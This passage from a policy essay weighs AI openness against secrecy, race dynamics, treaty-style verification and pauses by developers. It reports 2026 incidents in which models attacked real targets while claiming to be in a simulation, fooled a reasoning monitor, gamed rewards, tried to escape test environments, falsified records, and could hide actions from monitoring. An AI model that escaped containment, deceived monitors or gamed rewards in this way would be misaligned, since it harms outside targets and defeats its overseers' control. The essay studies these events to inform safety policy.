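| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Coordinated pace, or ideal openness | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until the racing companies devoted half their computing power to research. He also acknowledges that, in practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and that foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would read the findings too.

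Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom worries about openness that brings rivals closer together while the first to finish still wins an enormous prize. Gan describes openness so complete that nobody can win the prize by being faster. This suggests that partial publication of research methods may be the most dangerous policy, since it shortens the lead but keeps the reward for being first. Companies are unlikely to publish everything voluntarily, because complete publication works by making it unprofitable to get ahead.

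There is also a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were ahead were less likely to choose the unsafe option, while those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. Participants' general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their later unsafe choices after accounting for their position and the course of the game. A published ranking might therefore lead the leader to take fewer risks and everyone else to take more. But the participants were not running AI companies, and those companies can already compare their released models on public benchmarks.

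### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he feared the resulting race would be won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. In the AI Futures Project essay, he gives several reasons for changing his mind.

He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. If so, news of a competitor's progress can't make them much less careful. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spies and hackers, so secrecy would mostly keep the American public uninformed. He used to believe that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AI was for good people to build it first, but he now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people will be tempted to abuse their power.

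*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is itself likely to promote secrecy, which makes robust public debate about the risks harder. A company that keeps quiet because it fears its competitors may not use the time it gains to be careful.

Kokotajlo overstates his first reason. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 shows that developers sometimes give up speed for safety. Alarming news about a competitor could still make such delays shorter or rarer.

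His point about spies is also less convincing for competition between American companies, which probably can't spy on one another as well as a foreign government can. If a company had to publish its best internal results, competitors would learn which goals were achievable and could use those results to persuade investors to spend more. If it also gave thousands of researchers access to its unreleased models, some might help a competitor train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

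A rival can benefit even from an announcement that withholds details. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model but hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a comparable model with open weights the following January. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek, but it showed that this line of research was worth pursuing.

How much this matters depends on whether companies are more careful when their rivals are further behind. A company with a comfortable lead has time for safety work, but it could use that time to build a stronger product instead. Competitors also get much of the information already. Bostrom notes that ideas spread when staff change jobs, and investors hear things that the public doesn't. Newspaper readers who hear the same rumours may dismiss them as hype.

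The objection is strongest when a company publishes its results and its rivals do not. If only the most careful developers disclose, the least careful ones learn the most and share nothing in return. A law requiring every developer to disclose results would remove this disadvantage, at least within one country.

### The national-security case for secrecy

A government may have good reason to trust its own companies with advanced AI more than it trusts a hostile state. If it makes those companies publish their methods, the hostile state gets them without having to publish anything in return, and the disclosure can't be undone. A country that keeps its lead has time to pause for safety work and can offer its rival a deal from a position of strength.

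Secrets can still be worth keeping even though spies will steal some of them, because stolen information may be incomplete, late or false, and the thief has to spend time checking it. Kokotajlo uses the Manhattan Project to show that secrets leak, but it also shows how much a leak can help a rival. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American design that spies had obtained, and historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. This suggests that the technical secrets were well worth protecting.

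The government could still disclose some information. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the Manhattan Project that left out important details of how to build a bomb. Kokotajlo's compromise would also disclose only some information. He argues that safety cases and reports of internal capabilities would mostly tell the Chinese government things it already knew or couldn't use to go faster.

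Secrecy can also make a rival look more dangerous than it is. In 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the following year, satellite photographs had shown that it had very few. This removed one mistaken reason for the arms race, but the United States kept building missiles, so accurate information doesn't necessarily end a race.

A similar mistake about AI could do great harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. An official who can't see how far a rival has got will struggle to show that taking such a risk is unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't cover this danger, because its teams may lack information about their rivals but never have false beliefs about them.

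### Checking that a rival has slowed down

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to Fudenberg and Koh in *Racing to Ruin*. Companies or countries that agree to slow down will want to check that the others are keeping their word, which they can't do under strict secrecy.

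The agreement doesn't have to make everything public. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could visit the other country's bases and count the warheads on selected missiles without learning how to build them. Inspectors of AI companies could similarly check how much computing power a company was using and whether it was training a new model. But AI secrets are harder to protect, because an inspector who saw a better training method could remember it and take it home.

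The United States and China could deal with this in several ways:

- They could publish nearly all AI research but keep the weights in guarded data centres. Anyone could then look for signs of cheating. However, a hidden project elsewhere could copy the methods.
- They could station inspectors in the data centres and publish only edited reports. Fewer methods would leak, but the public would have to trust the inspectors and whoever edited the reports.
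- They could require researchers and inspectors to stay on a sealed site. This would protect the methods best, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about whether the work was safe.

The choice between publishing research and showing it only to inspectors depends on whether we fear secret projects more than bad decisions by a few officials and company leaders. Publishing also changes companies' incentives. A company would gain much less from a design that made its model more powerful but its reasoning harder to read if every competitor could immediately copy it. If only inspectors could see the design, the company might still adopt it and then try to persuade them that it was harmless.

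However, a company that has to publish every safety test result may avoid tests that are likely to embarrass it. It would also need to be required to run those tests.

The need to check compliance is therefore a strong reason to let rivals inspect each other, but a weaker reason to publish everything. Public access would still allow more people to notice cheating, and would make it harder for two governments to ignore a violation that suited them both.

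### Which disclosures help a rival?

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) divides information about AI into technical information, such as papers, data and code, and strategic information, such as a developer's goals and forecasts. She considers papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because the code is hard to reconstruct from them. She also suggests that a developer could publish the code that defines a system's goal but not the code that makes the system good at achieving that goal. Outsiders could then criticise the goal without being able to copy the system.

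This distinction is useful, but strategic information can also be harmful. A forecast that a company will finish an advanced system next spring gives rivals no technical help, but it could make them hurry. We need to ask both whether a disclosure helps rivals build their systems and how it might change their behaviour.

| Disclosure | Does it help a rival build? | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
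| Training methods and code | Yes | Shortens the lead, unless everyone publishes at once |
| Test scores of an unreleased model | A little, by showing what is possible | Uncertain, since they may alarm rivals or correct an exaggerated fear |
| Safety techniques | Sometimes | Usually small, but some also make products better |
| Safety cases and incident reports | Hardly, if they leave out design details | Small |
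| Amount of computing power in use | Hardly | Lets rivals check that a pause is real |

Safety techniques can be hard to separate from progress in AI. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers, which later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. This overlap isn't a good reason to hide safety techniques, since a rival that uses them may also build a safer model.

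A safety measure can be worth having even if it encourages developers to speed up. In one of Gan's calculations, every company has to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent. The companies respond by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 percent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent.

The risk of making rivals race harder is a strong reason not to make one company or one country publish its training methods, but a poor reason to withhold safety cases or incident reports. OpenAI could have warned other developers about its agents' unauthorised messages without explaining how it had trained the agents.

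Test scores are the hardest case. A developer could give the exact scores to a regulator and tell the public only that its model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. Rivals would still learn that such a model was possible, but they would learn less about how far ahead its developer was. Defenders would still get an early warning.

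## Does scrutiny help if a failure is irreversible or too fast?

An early warning is useful only if people can still act on it. Error correction needs a failure to be:

- visible, so that somebody notices it or its effects;
- survivable, so that people still have the means to repair the damage;
- slower than the response, so that they can stop it before the harm spreads too far.

Ordinary software usually meets these conditions. If a banking app shows the wrong balances, customers complain, the bank restores the figures from a backup, and programmers fix the app within days. Critics argue that advanced AI could violate any of these conditions, and that violating just one would be enough to defeat the case for scrutiny.

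### Faults that stay hidden

Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents shows how a failure can go unnoticed. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts before it disclosed three breaches on 30 July 2026. The search missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access, which contained a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering records to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

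Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. After the incidents, the company tested whether its monitoring software would have caught them. Software that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the worst case, because the model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody could get hurt.

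In July, Anthropic's staff reported that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. Staff later reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

Anthropic found no sign that its models had concealed their actions or pursued goals beyond the task. OpenAI's agents falsified some records, but in small trials that were easy to spot. Neither company has reported a system that hid a long-term plan. These findings are only weakly reassuring, because investigators are least likely to find the most successful concealment.

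### A failure that allows no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known argument about irreversibility in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can learn from their mistakes while AI is too weak to overpower humanity, and that every method engineers have for controlling AI comes from that period. Once a system is strong enough to win a conflict with humanity, those methods have to work on the first attempt, under conditions nobody could test beforehand, because no one will be left to improve them if they fail.

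Space probes pose a similar problem, because engineers can test a probe on the ground but can't retrieve it for repairs after launch. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software supplied figures in imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Competent people made this simple mistake, and any of them could have fixed it before the launch.

The argument depends on a sharp change from systems people can correct to systems they can't. If abilities grow gradually and several developers have systems of similar strength, the first dangerous system may do great but limited damage. The change will be sharp if one system gets far ahead of everything that could restrain it, or behaves well until people almost certainly couldn't stop it.

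The incidents of 2026 can't settle this question. All of them were survivable, but Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect that from models at this level of capability. A failure can still be irreversible without killing everyone, since nobody can recall stolen weights or a published method of making a pathogen.

### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers help to show what scrutiny could achieve. Suppose a new model has N serious faults. A share r of them would cause irreversible harm if everyone missed them, and scrutiny has a chance q of catching each one in time. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one irreversible failure is:

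1 − (1 − r(1 − q))ᴺ

With 20 faults and r = 0.01, the result is:

| Chance of catching each fault in time (q) | Chance of an irreversible failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 2% |

Raising q from 50 to 90 percent therefore removes almost four-fifths of the risk. But the remaining 2 percent is the risk from only one model. If ten successive models each have 20 new faults, the total risk is about 18 percent, the same as for a single model with no scrutiny.

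The formula fails when some faults are hidden because it assumes q is the same for every fault. Suppose scrutiny can't catch two of the 20 faults, and each of those two has a 10 percent chance of causing irreversible harm. Even if q is 90 percent for the other 18, the risk rises from 2 to about 20 percent. A few hidden faults can outweigh all the others, so finding nine faults out of ten isn't very reassuring if the tenth is hidden.

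Linked faults that everyone misses together can combine to do more harm. For example, a weak barrier around a test does more harm if the alarm is broken too. Suppose critics usually catch everything, but one time in ten a gap in the monitoring hides all 20 faults at once. If each fault still does its harm separately, the risk of irreversible harm stays close to 2 percent. If the faults combine, and the combination has a 50 percent chance of being irreversible, the risk would be 5 percent.

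### Is AI too fast for institutions?

A fault that people can see still does damage if they respond too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He notes that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

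The EU's AI Act shows how much faster AI can advance than legislation. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than 51 months later. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 160-fold over that period. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

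California was much quicker. A state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. At the faster rate of one doubling every 4.2 months, task length grows about sevenfold in a year. The disclosure rules were added to the bill only in July, less than six months before it took effect.

If a legislature starts drafting a law only after a disaster, the law will usually come too late for the next few models. But AI doesn't become more dangerous in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete, and a law that requires a company to investigate alarms doesn't become outdated as soon as a new model appears.

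Officials can act faster if they already have the power. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials found it had similar abilities. These measures limited who could use the models but did not stop anyone from training the next ones.

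A company can respond internally within minutes. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's four incidents each involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a one-hour response would have been fast enough to interrupt them if the alarm had gone off early.

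An agent that could do irreversible damage in five minutes would need an automatic stop. Neither the public nor a regulator could take part in the decision to stop it. Outsiders would have to check beforehand that the stop covers the right activity and that a capable agent can't get around it.

### Do small failures give enough warning?

Advocates of scrutiny reply that large failures rarely come without smaller ones first, and that open publication lets everyone learn from the small ones. An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives this some support. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, although nobody had trained it to do that. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models,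 misbehaved less. Cheating in training, which does little harm itself, can therefore be an early sign of much worse behavior.

Companies have also built tests from past failures. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its job. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards targeted the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and the newer Astra never did. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident and found that the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

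These improvements are encouraging, but both companies tested their own models in artificial conditions. A model that passes a test based on the last accident may still cause a different one. Anthropic is cautious about its own result because its newer models correctly said they were in a simulation before they did anything harmful.

People also have to take the warnings seriously. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same misbehavior, including reckless pursuit of a task, in published system cards before the incidents became public. These descriptions did not lead Anthropic or its readers to prevent the breaches.

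### What happened in the pauses of 2026

Another reply is that scrutiny can lead to a halt while a failure is still small. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their work several times in 2026, for different reasons.

| What the company paused | What prompted it | How long | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid part of a training run, February | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training lost | The faulty training tasks |
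| Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks, April | Flawed tasks were appearing faster than staff could review them | About a month | A new review system; staff fixed over 10% of the tasks |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer | The Hugging Face attack and signs of Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation and much wider monitoring |
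| Anthropic paused outside cyber tests and its riskier training tasks, summer | The breaches it had found in July | Several weeks | Automatic blocking and new rules for testing partners |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, September | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | No internet access; repairs to newly found flaws |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model, November | A decision to require better security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January | Staff moved to safety work; limits on using new models for research |

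Outside scrutiny contributed most to the two summer pauses. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to investigate and find its own breaches, some of them months old. One company's disclosure thus helped expose another's failures, which is strong evidence for sharing incident reports.

The February and April measures came from Anthropic's own staff and monitoring, which shows that developers can correct errors without outside pressure, although the public learned the details only on 31 August. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

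OpenAI's September pause is less reassuring. It began 23 days after the company restarted its largest training run under the new safeguards. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) connected the pause to the disclosure of the agents' probes, while OpenAI attributed it to the model that had got online during training.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. They found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigurations that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses and that the agents found no easy way to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors. The August repairs had evidently left serious gaps, but the second pause gave OpenAI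 time to find some of them before another attack.

The public had little influence on when that pause ended. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, so outsiders could not question the repairs before training restarted. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

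The companies themselves decided when to start and end all six pauses. Anthropic once promised to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but it withdrew that promise in February, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Pauses also take substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

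The pauses are therefore evidence that a visible failure can make a company stop, but not that the company would stop in time if the first visible failure were irreversible.

### Would secrecy do any better?

The same objections apply to secrecy. If fifty independent critics miss a fault, the few experts on a secret project will probably miss it too. An irreversible failure would also harm people outside the project, who had no chance to object. Anthropic found its fourth breach because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider. A company that expected no outside review might never have noticed that its first search was incomplete.

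Secrecy helps if publication is itself the irreversible step. It may also protect a project's lead, leaving time for safety work, but fewer people could tell the staff what they had missed.

### Iterate, slow down or halt?

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) for acting on imperfect safety plans and improving them quickly. He points out that nuclear regulators study a limited set of ways a reactor core might fail. AI risks are much broader and vaguer, and mature methods for managing them could take decades to develop. He rejects delaying either AI or its regulation until then.

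He proposes instead that developers treat safety plans the way software companies treat early products. A developer would publish an "if-then commitment", such as a promise to add specific safeguards if a model gains a given ability, and revise it as problems appear. He thinks critics should worry less about whether the first version is rigorous and more about how often the developer revises it and whether it resolves the open questions.

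Revising a plan over time suits faults that people can survive and learn from. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, built tests from their incidents. But revisions can weaken a plan, as Anthropic's did when it withdrew a promise, so critics have to examine what changed as well as how often. An early version is useful only if there is time for a later one, and Karnofsky acknowledges that good evidence about some dangers may not exist until AI systems pose them.

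Others want to slow AI development, which would give critics and institutions more time to catch each fault. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted these tools to work before anyone needed them, because competition makes it hard for one company or country to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

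Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed embedded evaluators from outside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, ANI reported. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four largest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. A few days earlier, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

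Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay in a second essay, on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models.

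A six-week pause is a long time for a company with competitors, but it gives institutions little time to act. California took almost nine times as long to bring SB 53 into force, and even that was fast. The pause is also only partial, since Anthropic continues smaller experiments, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei says that only a law can make every company comply. He wants developers to assess the risks before each new training run and before internal use, and he wants a regulator with the power to ban the release of models that are too dangerous. President Trump, however, said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

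Slowing down raises q, the chance of catching each fault in time, but only for faults that people can find if they have longer to look. It does little about a system that behaves well whenever anyone checks it.

Those who fear such a system often want to halt the most dangerous AI development. AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people endorsed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

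Yudkowsky and Soares also want an international halt. If a serious fault in a superintelligent system is certain to be irreversible, r is 1, and a 90 percent chance of catching it still leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster from that fault alone. No regulator would accept those odds for an aircraft. Even Wildavsky made an exception for the most dangerous evils.

Karnofsky's objection to waiting applies here, because scientists may not learn how to control very capable systems without building some. Supporters of a halt can answer that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models. For example, Anthropic searched its training data to explain Mythos 5's biased reasoning and couldn't find a single root cause.

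A halt also makes sense only if the danger is great enough to justify giving up or postponing the benefits of more capable AI, such as better medicines. People will prefer to iterate if they think r is close to 0 and to halt if they think it is close to 1. Much of this disagreement will probably continue because nobody can measure r for systems that don't exist yet.

A halt would need inspectors to look for secret projects. It would also need developers to be open, because scientists could hardly reach a consensus that it was safe to resume if a few companies kept the relevant evidence to themselves.
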